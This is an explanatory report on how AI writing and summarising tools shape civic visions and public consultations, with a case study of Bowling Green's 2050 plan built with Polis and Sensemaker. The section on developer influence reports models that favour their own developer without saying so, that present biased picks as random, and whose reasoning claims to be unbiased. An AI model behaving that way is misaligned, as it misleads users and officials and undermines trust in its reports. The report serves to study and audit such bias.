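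Rewording also has a limit, because if a hundred towns all ask for an unusual vision, many of them may get the same one. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit instead of a fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44 per cent of the answers were durian and 34 per cent were rambutan.

A town that consults three companies' models may see much less variety than it expects. In the census, models that did not give the most common answer usually gave the same second choice. When asked for a condiment, for example, 91 per cent of the answers other than ketchup were mustard. Giving assistants different jobs might work better. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that this could expose writers to a wider range of ideas, though more assistants may also distract them.

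Some researchers instead try to change how people use the AI's suggestions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI's help with writing when researchers presented the AI in terms of values, which might leave more room for people's own ideas. In *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), 16 writers tried a tool that shows which parts of an AI text are typical of AI answers. Ten said it changed how they thought about AI text, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they wrote differently.

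The best-supported remedy is for people to come up with ideas before they involve AI. This worked for metaphors when writers came up with their own, and for stories when a person wrote the plan, although later rounds of AI revision removed some of the stories' variety. Residents therefore have good reason to list their own hopes before they see a model's suggestions. The results for revised stories suggest that people should also make the final changes to the text.

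### What this says about visions

No study appears to have measured how varied visions of a good future are with and without AI. The nearest work looks at other kinds of output. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) reports an informal test of AI-made images of the future, and *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that simulated discussions lean towards harmony.

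In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured people's values directly by having 200 US adults advise strangers on real dilemmas. Most of them first discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while 50 read a fixed AI text. Those who had a discussion then gave somewhat more weight to personal interests, mainly personal advancement, relative to social ones. The difference had disappeared by the next task. The researchers found no evidence that people's values had become more alike.

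Those results are compatible, because if everyone takes one step in the same direction, the distances between them stay the same. Likewise, towns' visions could all move towards personal success and still differ from one another as much as before. The study also had only 50 people in each group, and Rahman and colleagues note that a sample large enough to detect a shift in the average can still be too small to detect a change in the spread.

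The evidence from metaphors and stories makes it likely that AI would make visions more alike if towns used it to come up with the ideas. The size of the effect is much less clear, partly because visions written by people may already be very similar. "Welcoming" and "family oriented," for example, would suit many counties besides the one around Bowling Green. Researchers could measure this similarity by comparing visions published before chatbots became common, which would also avoid the AI-written answers that spoiled the human comparison for time metaphors.

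The other reason is that most of these experiments gave the model only a short request, whereas a consultation can give it thousands of comments about one place. If the model keeps the unusual comments, its summaries should differ from town to town. The findings apply much more directly to a planner who just names a town and asks for a vision for 2050.

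## How the model and its developer can influence what people write

If a hundred towns' visions grow more alike, the companies behind the models partly determine which ideas they converge on. The result usually comes from separate choices by the model's developer, the company behind the consultation tool and the town itself, rather than from anyone's plan.

### Where the influence enters

A model's political leaning seems to come more from the later stage of training, in which the developer adjusts its answers, than from the text it first learned from. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put questions from US election surveys to three open models before and after that stage. Most of the answers were near the political centre before it, but afterwards all three models answered much like voters who call themselves strong Democrats.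 Three models are too few to settle the matter.

Developers also write rules for how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model, Claude. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's constitution covers how Claude should pursue moral values and how it should relate to Anthropic.

Whoever builds the consultation tool makes the next set of choices. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines a US state that receives 15,000 comments on healthcare in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many of the Spanish comments are about undocumented residents' access to care, but the tool files them under "access and affordability". It also reports a dispute between supporters of rural clinics and supporters of urban hospitals as agreement on "expanding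 healthcare infrastructure". Such problems with categories are familiar. Zaghouani expects a model trained on English parliamentary debates to misread Arabic arguments based on *shura*, a form of consultation that carries religious and communal authority.

The order in which a tool shows comments also matters. Weinberg points out that a ranking based on common keywords can push a comment connecting housing with pollution far down the list, because few other people have made that connection. The town also influences responses through the question it asks. Asking "How should we grow?" rules out staying the same size.

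### Writing with a slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on how a model can influence what people write. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

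People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of the effect. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect was smaller but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the post. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Few people noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, and even when the assistant contradicted their own views, only about 30 per cent did.

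Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later ran two more experiments with newer models. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, the assistant's users ended up nearly half a point more supportive of the tests than people who had written alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted none of the suggestions.

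In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. The researchers warned some people about the bias before the task and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. It is not known how long the shift lasts.

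A resident can reasonably call a text their own if they had a real chance to refuse the parts they disliked. These results complicate the argument from authorship, because the views of people who refused every suggestion still shifted, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

However, the researchers had deliberately given these assistants a strong slant. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on interviews with 19 people who had written with such an assistant, defends using an extreme case on the grounds that it makes the process easier to observe. That is reasonable, but an extreme case doesn't show how much an ordinary product influences people.

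Aldahoul and colleagues tested this with 1,523 people in the United States, who had three-minute conversations with models about guns, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers chose models with the most liberal and most conservative positions. When told to argue for one side, the models moved people towards it by 10.6 percentage points more than when they had no such instruction. Without the instruction, the models had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest shift the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

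The tool's hidden instructions therefore seem to affect people's opinions more than the model's own leaning does. A town should ask its supplier for those instructions before it asks about the model's politics. But the test used three-minute conversations, which differ from writing a text together, and nobody appears to have repeated it with unslanted writing assistants.

### What an ordinary assistant does to the text

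An assistant can misrepresent people without changing their minds. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues studied this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). In their main experiment, 1,501 UK adults each rated their agreement with a political proposal, listed reasons, and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion.

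People changed the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. Another 10,017 people then judged the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The table shows some of the differences.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI, in points on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
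| Writer feels hope | +9.1 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's political opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer feels anger | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated, richer and much more likely to be native English speakers. If residents used these assistants in a consultation, their town would seem more cheerful and prosperous to officials than it really is. This could be especially misleading for a vision, which depends on knowing what people are unhappy about. A tenant who is furious about damp walls might seem to be looking forward to better housing.

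The distortion was smaller when people gave the AI more of their own writing. Across 20 impressions, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a rating of how strongly the person agreed, and 4.8 when it received the person's full paragraph and was asked to rewrite it. So a town that wants to help people write should first ask for their own words, however rough, and keep them.

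A model can change a writer's argument even when asked only for light edits. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". The edit removed the student's "perhaps" and added the goal of adopting the cars. The three models' edits shifted the essays in a common direction, whereas the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied.

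Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and found that nearly 70 per cent more essays took a neutral position with heavy AI use. This evidence is weaker because they assigned access to AI at random but let participants choose how much to use it. Those with no firm opinion may have relied on it more.

The neutral essays seem to conflict with the finding that AI makes people look more extreme. The results probably differ because Röttger and colleagues always told the model what the writer thought. A model may exaggerate an opinion it is given but write a balanced one when it is given none. If so, residents who ask AI "what should I say about the town's future?" would get a moderate answer, while those who tell it they oppose a bypass would sound more certain than they are.

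### Which way models lean, and why the measures disagree

Researchers usually measure a model's political leaning by giving it a questionnaire and comparing its answers with those of voters or politicians. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested 66 models on both a Swiss policy questionnaire and real proposals from Swiss referendums, and the two tests gave different results. Aldahoul and colleagues, who studied 43 models, also found that results differed across several American tests.

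| Test | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss questionnaire (Barmettler) | Answered 75 policy questions | Left of centre |
| Swiss referendums (Barmettler) | Voted on specific proposals | Closest to centrist parties |
| US voter survey (Aldahoul and colleagues) | Supported or opposed 46 policies | All on the Democratic side |
| Votes in the US Congress (Aldahoul and colleagues) | Voted on 1,221 bills and resolutions | Moderate on party issues, liberal on civil rights |
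| Real users' political questions (Aldahoul and colleagues) | Answered 883 questions in ordinary conversation | Mostly neutral, and otherwise more often liberal than conservative |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group, since a model can be to the left of most voters and still fall between the two parties in Congress. Differences between the tasks also contribute. A bill's title often does not reveal which side would support it, so a model's votes may not follow a clear political pattern, whereas there is little doubt about which side an answer to a survey question on abortion belongs to. Two of Barmettler's models voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the referendums, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution about change than a political leaning.

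*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages with 300 variations of a popular political quiz. Most of the models were on the libertarian left on average, but their positions changed considerably depending on the instructions, the language and the format of the answers.

The tests of general principles are probably more relevant to visions than the referendums are, because a vision states ideals and usually leaves the costs and legal detail for later. If so, the leftward lean matters more for a town's vision than for its budget. The average can still mislead, because a model's lean can vary by topic. Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare and immigration but a strongly conservative one on policing, so a vision written with it could lean left in the chapter on clinics and right in the chapter on safety.

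A model's answers can also change with the language people use, which is a problem for towns that use a model to include more people. In Barmettler's study, the share of answers that stayed the same across languages ranged from 50 per cent for a Mistral model to 98 per cent for GPT-5.4. With a model at the lower end, residents who write in different languages might receive help that favours different views.

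Cultural leanings are harder to measure because people disagree about what belongs to a culture. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), a Google survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries, found that 48 per cent named religion or tradition among the three identities most important to their culture, more than chose anything else. The survey didn't test any models, but its finding is a reason to check whether a draft has kept residents' references to faith or replaced them with "community values".

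### What developers gain from a picture of the future

An AI company has a commercial interest in futures that contain a lot of AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models recommended AI in most of their lists of advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups, and usually put it first. When the researchers changed only a job's title to one related to AI, models predicted a salary about 10 per cent higher. A town that asks a model for ideas about its economy in 2050 might therefore find AI near the top of the list. That may be good advice, but the salary result suggests that models overrate AI.

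Some models also favour their own developers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that, in word-association tests, models overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own companies and chief executives over competitors'. Betley and colleagues looked for effects on practical advice, using a user who was considering investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI boom was to collapse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and its answers mostly did not mention that the choice of company had affected them. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

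Betley and colleagues designed most of the tests using Claude, and many of the effects were small, so they warn against ranking developers by these results. In another test, which is closer to what a consultation tool does, they asked models to break a tie by picking at random between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities that they rated higher when asked directly, and mostly presented the choice as random. A tool that picks "a few typical comments" for the front page could favor some comments in the same way, and readers would not notice.

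The companies' leaders also publish their own visions. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Barkett reads both as claims to authority over the future by people nobody elected to define it. Altman presents AI as the next age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, rather than as something companies chose to build. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, but he also predicts doubled lifespans and the lasting victory of liberal democracy. Both mention risks but don't adjust their forecasts for them, and neither discusses investors or competitors. Both describe people in poor countries as beneficiaries, but those people had no part in writing the essays.

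This is a close reading of two texts, and Barkett says it cannot show whether readers were persuaded. Its argument is also hard to prove wrong, because Barkett counts Amodei's modesty as a way of gaining authority. Barkett answers that real caution would have narrowed the predictions. This answer is only partly convincing, because Amodei also lists five things that limit how much intelligence can speed up progress.

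An essay by a chief executive does not show that the company's model will describe the same future when drafting a town's vision. Nobody seems to have tested this. A simple test would be to give several models the same residents' comments, none of which mention AI, and count how often AI appears in the drafts.

### Whether human facilitators steer any less

Human facilitators and consultants steer people too. They choose the questions, decide which remarks to record, and often write the summary. When Google DeepMind compared its Habermas Machine with human mediators, outside readers thought the mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to express the writer's own opinion. A town that rejects AI because of its bias may end up hiring a consultant who is more biased.

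A model that slants every town's vision in the same direction can shift a region more than human facilitators whose slants are larger but unrelated. Suppose facilitators in 100 towns each push their town's vision five points towards their own politics on a 100-point scale, and their politics are unrelated. The pushes mostly cancel out, so the average across all the towns typically moves by only about half a point (5 divided by the square root of 100). If one model pushes every town's vision two points in the same direction, the average moves by two points, even though each town's vision is closer to what its residents wanted than it would be with a facilitator.

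Human facilitators share training, and a large consultancy may use one template for dozens of clients, so their work is not independent. Even so, models seem unusually consistent with one another. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all shifted readers' impressions significantly in the same direction on 18 of 20 scales, and no two models shifted them significantly in opposite directions on any scale.

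Residents can also watch a facilitator work, object on the spot, and ask who is paying, none of which they can do with a tool's hidden instructions. However, a model is easier to check afterwards, because an auditor can run it again on the same comments with one detail changed, which is how Betley and colleagues found the biases they reported. Nobody can repeat a facilitator's weekend with a different facilitator. An auditor can rerun the model this way only if the town has kept the original comments, the instructions and a record of the exact version of the model.

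### Safeguards

Warnings are the easiest safeguard to add, but the evidence that they work is weak. They failed in the experiment with slanted assistants and in a study of 669 writers by Röttger and colleagues, in which some saw a notice about how AI tends to change a text. Those writers edited the AI's version about as often as the others did and were about as likely to prefer it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a message after the conversation lowered, by at most about five percentage points, the share of people who kept the book they had selected. A town should still tell residents when it uses AI, because they have a right to know, but it cannot rely on the notice to protect them.

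Röttger and colleagues had more success by changing the tool. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help. They then had it write several versions and used a program, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the increase in extremeness from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's text fell from 59 to 49 per cent, so a company that competes for users has little reason to offer this method. A public authority could require it, because it needs an accurate record more than satisfied customers.

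Published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, let outsiders see what a developer intends and object to it. They don't show what the model does, so they are most useful when somebody tests the model against them. Betley and colleagues found undisclosed biases in Claude models that Anthropic's reports described as highly honest overall.

The public can also help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to let about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. Weinberg calls such experiments promising but "still nascent". They show that a company can train a model on principles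 the public has chosen. But Anthropic decided how much of the result to use, and a group of Americans cannot represent the views of people elsewhere, such as those in a town in Senegal.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, give a town more control. It can keep the same version for years, see every instruction, and read the model's full reasoning, whereas a closed model may provide only a summary. In one of the tests by Betley and colleagues, the reasoning of open Qwen models often described how values had affected an answer, while Claude models wrote that they were unbiased. But open models aren't necessarily neutral. The three models that moved left in later training were all open, and DeepSeek's model distorted people's paragraphs about as much as Claude and ChatGPT did.

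Having several models summarise the same comments catches the faults that they don't share. If one model favours its own developer or misreads Spanish, its summary will differ from the others and someone can investigate. This method is much less effective against shared faults, such as the tendency to make angry people sound hopeful, and agreement between the models could then give a town false confidence. People would find more of these faults by comparing the summaries with a random sample of the original comments.

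Checking these tools takes skill and authority, and Weinberg argues that public institutions mostly lack both. Few have staff who can evaluate the tools, and institutions often give up their right to audit them or barely use it. No international standard exists for AI in public deliberation, although election technology has one form of international monitoring. Weinberg proposes open tools under public control, and independent tests of whether a tool preserves rare and dissenting views at least as well as human summarisers do. Tools that failed would be barred from public consultations. Residents would see how the tool had classified their own comments and could correct the summary before officials received it.

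Weinberg supports these proposals mainly with hypothetical cases. The correction step is the easiest to adopt, because the farmer whose objection has become "support for green space" can spot the mistake without knowing anything about AI. But it misses slants that individuals can't see, such as a change in tone across thousands of comments. Finding those takes statistical tests that a county with one or two planners can't run, so a state or national body would have to test the common tools for many towns.

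## Two city plans built from opinions sorted by AI

AI sorted residents' opinions for both Bowling Green's and Tokyo's plans for 2050. Bowling Green's plan is easier to check, because the organisers published the residents' ideas and votes, a report on the results, a later analysis for planners, and the plan itself. Anyone can see whether an idea that residents liked appears in the plan.

### From a workshop to a plan

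Doug Gorman, the elected head of Warren County's government, took office in 2023. That summer, more than 40 local leaders spent a day imagining the area at twice its size. Sam Ford of InnoEngine, a local consultancy, led the workshop with Sangita Shresthova of the University of Southern California, where its method was developed. Gorman later brought together around 100 leaders and wanted each to contact four or five other people, according to PBS. By autumn 2024, volunteers were meeting monthly in eight groups on housing, infrastructure, public health, economic development, talent, tourism, quality of life and storytelling.

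The wider public then joined. Over 33 days in February and March 2025, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes and posted 3,940 ideas on Polis, according to Polygraph's public report on the results, *We Asked. You answered*. The table shows who did each part of the work.

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Imagined the area in 2050 (summer 2023) | Local leaders |
| Posted ideas and voted (early 2025) | Residents |
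| Translated ideas between languages | Software |
| Grouped voters by their votes | Polis, with statistics and no language model |
| Sorted ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, and summarised them | Sensemaker, with Google's Gemini model |
| Designed the public report (April 2025) | InnoEngine and Polygraph, a design studio |
| Read the results and wrote recommendations (2025) | The eight volunteer groups |
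| Combined the recommendations into nine initiatives (early 2026) | InnoEngine, guided by a steering committee |

AI therefore translated, sorted and summarised, and people chose what went into the plan. In 2025, Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* said that the volunteer groups would write the final document, but InnoEngine did the synthesis instead, under a committee of five local government representatives and one from the chamber of commerce. The volunteers weren't a cross-section of residents. Warren County lists nearly all of them with an employer or organisation, and only three simply as local residents.

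### How Polis groups voters

Polis does not read the statements. The team behind it, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it forms groups from the votes alone:

1. The program makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
2. If a person has not voted on a statement, the program fills the gap with the average vote of those who have.
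3. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
4. It finds the two directions along which voters differ most, and uses them as the axes of a map on which every voter is a point.
5. It divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that best keeps similar voters together and different ones apart.

In Bowling Green, the average participant voted 131 times, on about 3 per cent of the statements, so roughly 97 per cent of such a table would be averages standing in for missing votes. These averages pull people towards the middle of the map. To correct for this, Polis moves each person outwards by a factor of √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that the person voted on. For the average participant, the factor would be about 5.5. Small and colleagues warn that the correction can be too strong early on, because Polis tends to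 show people the most revealing statements first. With so few votes per person, the groups are a rough guide to who thinks alike.

### How it scores agreement across groups

For each statement, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, and multiplies the estimates together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the same formula as the 2021 article:

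Estimate for one group = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a neutral estimate of one half for a group that has not yet voted. "All votes" includes passes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

Suppose 100 residents vote on where to build homes, and Polis has found a group of 80 and a group of 20:

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
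| "Build on the fields" | 78 agree: 79/82 = 0.963 | 2 agree: 3/22 = 0.136 | 0.131 |
| "Build on the old railway yard first" | 56 agree: 57/82 = 0.695 | 14 agree: 15/22 = 0.682 | 0.474 |

The fields have 80 supporters and the railway yard has 70, but the yard scores far higher because most people in each group like it. The designers intended a small group to be able to stop a popular statement from scoring well.

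However, that protection works only if Polis puts the minority in its own group. If it had instead split the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with supporters of each statement spread evenly between them, the fields would have scored (41/52)², or 0.62, and the railway yard (36/52)², or 0.48. The ranking would have reversed without anyone changing their vote. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary considerably with the choice of groups, and in Bowling Green that choice depended on a table made up mostly of averages.

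The score also does little to penalise ideas with few votes. Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* (2025) listed five ideas that nobody had opposed. Each had between 28 and 58 votes, while the average idea had about 263. An idea with 14 votes for and none against in each of two groups scores 0.88, while one that 900 out of 1,000 people support in each group scores 0.81. Even if one voter in ten disliked an idea, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that the first 28 all agreed with it, so among thousands of ideas, some will look unanimous by luck.

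### What Sensemaker did with the ideas

Sensemaker first uses a language model to propose topics and subtopics for the ideas and assign each idea to one or more of them. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* reports that when the company repeated this step, about 90 per cent of statements were assigned to the same topics. At that rate, nearly 400 of Bowling Green's ideas could have changed topics if the organisers had run the tool again. The 90 per cent figure measures consistency, so it doesn't show how many ideas were sorted correctly.

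The tool uses only votes to select statements for its sections on "common ground" and "differences of opinion", and excludes any with fewer than 20 votes. The model then summarises the selected statements, with links to the originals. This is a sensible safeguard against a model's bias towards some ideas, since the model does not select the statements.

By contrast, the model writes the descriptions of themes from the text of the ideas, without using the votes, and the overview of the whole conversation draws on those descriptions. The AI-written highlights on Bowling Green's results page begin by reporting "strong support" for more arts and culture. If Sensemaker wrote them in its usual way, that probably means many people posted such ideas, but a reader could easily think many people voted for them.

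Gorman seems to have read one of the counts this way. In Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*, he points out that residents had 330 ideas for entertainment venues and activities, more than in any other category, and says such data can be a "gamechanger" for setting priorities. But it is much easier to think of different venues, such as an aquarium, a bowling alley or a concert hall, than different ways to fix a congested road. The count also depends on how the model divides ideas into categories. Roads and traffic had 209 ideas, but parking, public transport, and walking and cycling were separate subtopics with another 242 in total (some ideas may be in more than one).

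Sorting a thousand statements cost less than a dollar in April 2025, so a county could afford to run the tool several times and compare the results.

### Looking for residents' ideas in the plan

InnoEngine and the county presented nine priority initiatives on April 30, 2026. In short, these are:

1. Tell a single story about the region.
2. Attract new types of talent.
3. Support start-ups and innovation.
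4. Invest in learning from childhood through adulthood.
5. Create career pathways for groups such as refugees, veterans and people returning to work.
6. Find new approaches to land use, housing and infrastructure.
7. Improve quality of life for residents and visitors.
8. Build health into every policy.
9. Work in five-year plans.

The table compares them with some of the ideas residents supported most. Some of the evidence comes from BG 2050 (2026), an analysis that translates the votes into the categories planners use. The row on medical specialists comes from Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*.

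| What residents wanted | Evidence of support | What the nine initiatives include |
|---|---|---|
| Colleges and employers training graduates together | 52 agreed, none disagreed | Internships, apprenticeships and a workforce academy (4, 5) |
| More medical specialists | Among the most agreed-upon ideas | Recruitment in obstetrics, mental health and other fields (8) |
| A redeveloped riverfront | Over 80% positive | Restaurants, music and recreation by the river (7) |
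| Homes that young people can afford | 29 agreed, none disagreed | More types of housing, symposiums, possible use of public land (6) |
| Protected farmland | Very strong support | A study of a land trust and new zoning (6) |
| Sidewalks and safer crossings | Overwhelming support | Greenways and "non-car transport", but no sidewalks (6) |
| Less congestion on Scottsville Road | One of the most immediate concerns | Nothing specific |
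| Flood and stormwater protection | Among the most urgent concerns | Nothing specific |
| Passenger rail to Nashville | Especially strong enthusiasm | Nothing |

The nine initiatives clearly include five of the nine ideas. The missing ones are mostly about roads, drains and pavements. The word "traffic" appears once in the initiatives, where it refers to the additional customers that the drafters hope bourbon tourism will bring to restaurants and shops.

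Volunteers may have thought that engineers and state agencies were already handling those problems. The omissions are also not final, because the county's new comprehensive plan is the document that will guide zoning and public investment. BG 2050's analysis, written for that plan, gives prominence to sidewalks, flooding and Scottsville Road. Residents who want a sidewalk should therefore check the comprehensive plan before deciding whether anyone listened.

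Some of the initiatives have weaker support in the votes. The first initiative, on storytelling, proposes common branding, an ambassador programme and a shared events calendar. Residents posted 237 ideas about community pride and image, so the subject mattered to them, but BG 2050 doesn't list regional branding among their main priorities. Storytelling already had its own volunteer group months before the consultation opened, which probably explains its place in the plan better than the votes do.

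The initiatives on talent and innovation have more mixed support from residents. Residents strongly supported better-paid jobs, accelerators and help for small businesses, all of which are in the plan. They were lukewarm about promoting Bowling Green as a "tech hub" and mostly disliked explicitly AI-centred branding. The drafters avoided both labels but proposed laboratories with access to AI and a concierge service for talented people thinking of moving to the area. Residents also liked music venues and indoor attractions for families but had mixed views on large-scale entertainment projects. The plan still includes a bigger convention centre and a proposal to explore an upscale amphitheatre.

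BG 2050 sorted ideas with a "Consensus Index", which measures how evenly support is spread across groups of voters. It distinguishes broad support, shared dislike and polarisation. This is more useful than a list of popular ideas because it shows planners where they will meet resistance. For example, residents broadly wanted more affordable housing but were divided over rent regulation and high-rise towers. But BG 2050 does not give the index's formula, and people used their own judgment to assign ideas to planning categories, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results.

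### Whether the consultation changed the plan

Finding an idea in both places does not show that it came from residents. Almost any county plan would include job training and housing, and hospital staff in the public health group presumably already knew about the shortage of specialists.

The riverfront is Gorman's most frequent example. He told Google Cloud that the data had enabled the county to begin funding talks with the federal government. That is a real use of the results, though he did not say that any money had followed. The project was also well advanced by the time the plan appeared. WNKY's *Bowling Green Young Professionals discuss building tomorrow today* reported early in 2026 that the first of its four phases was under way. Grocery stores are a similar case. Residents often asked for more of them, and WNKY's *Warren County eyes future growth* reported that Gorman highlighted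 a new Publix supermarket at a county meeting, though supermarket chains choose their sites for their own reasons.

Bowling Green had also consulted residents on Polis in 2018, before today's language models existed. More than 2,000 people took part, and *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* lists traffic, local development, job training and education among the subjects they agreed on. The organisers of the 2025 consultation reached about four times as many people and collected over six times as many statements. But some of the main findings were similar to those from 2018, and traffic relief still did not become a priority in the plan.

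Lukensmeyer (2026) writes in *Democracy in Practice* that residents could trace the connections from what they had said to the final vision, but the published plan doesn't support this. None of its nine initiatives cites a resident's idea or a vote count, so a resident would have to search the data and guess which ideas the drafters had used.

The volunteer groups met for months before the consultation and read its results only later, so a better test is possible. If they kept notes, they could publish what they intended to recommend before and after reading the results. An idea that appears only in the later notes would be good evidence that the consultation influenced the groups, especially if it matches something unusual that residents posted. The county could also add a page to the plan that links each initiative to the ideas behind it and explains why popular ideas such as sidewalks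 are missing.

### Who took part

Lukensmeyer also writes that participants' demographics "closely mirrored the community", but gives no source. According to Polygraph, the consultation stored no demographic data. Jigsaw surveyed some participants afterwards and may have asked about age or income, but that would describe only the people who answered. The claim may be true, but nobody has published evidence for it.

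The same article puts participation at about 10 per cent of the community's population. That is roughly right for the city of Bowling Green, but the consultation covered all of Warren County, where the 7,890 participants would be about 5 per cent of the population. Some participants may not have lived there at all, because the organisers also invited people who worked or spent time in the county. Lukensmeyer also writes that residents submitted 2,000 ideas, in which the AI found 3,940 "concepts", but Jigsaw and Google Cloud both report that residents shared 3,940 ideas. The article appeared in *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, so later writers may well treat it as an independent check on the project's figures.

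The organisers tried to reach people who don't attend public meetings. NACo, the national association of county governments, reports that the county wanted to hear from people of all ages, races and backgrounds. InnoEngine visited churches and mosques and handed out material in several languages. Gizmodo reports that automatic translation helped to reach immigrants. It mentions Daniel Tarnagda, who came from Burkina Faso and leads a football team of young immigrants who struggle with English. Tarnagda welcomed the approach, but the county lists him as a member of the infrastructure group, so he was not an outside observer.

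Without demographic data, organisers cannot know how well their outreach worked, or give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, as pollsters routinely do. Lukensmeyer says that representativeness "remained elusive" in Engaged California, a state programme of online consultations, and Bowling Green had no obvious advantage that would have solved the problem. A county could keep the main consultation anonymous and also ask a few hundred randomly chosen residents to vote on the most popular ideas. If the two sets of votes were similar, the county would have much better grounds for saying that the results represent the community.

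Jigsaw says it built and tested Sensemaker for English, so ideas in other languages had to be translated before the model could sort them as reliably as the rest. None of the published results show whether those ideas ended up in the right categories.

### Google's figures

Most of the numbers about the project's success come from Google, which supplied the AI and sells the cloud service that Sensemaker normally runs on.

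- Local leaders estimated that the AI-written report saved them an average of 28 days of sifting through comments.
- Of the leaders surveyed, 90 per cent said that they understood better what the community wanted.
- Of the residents surveyed, 83 per cent thought the report would lead to a better plan.

Google does not say how many people answered or how it chose them. The 28 days are the leaders' guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. The AI surely saved a lot of time, since reading and sorting nearly 4,000 ideas by hand is slow. Timing three people as they sorted a sample of the ideas would help measure how much, and would also show whether they arrived at the same topics. The residents gave their opinion of the report before there was a plan to judge.

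Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls the consultation "the largest town hall in United States history", while Google Cloud calls it only one of the largest. Lukensmeyer describes a discussion of Social Security in 1998 and 1999 that involved nearly 45,000 Americans in all 50 states. Neither was a single meeting, since the Social Security discussion was a series of events and the consultation was a month of voting on a website.

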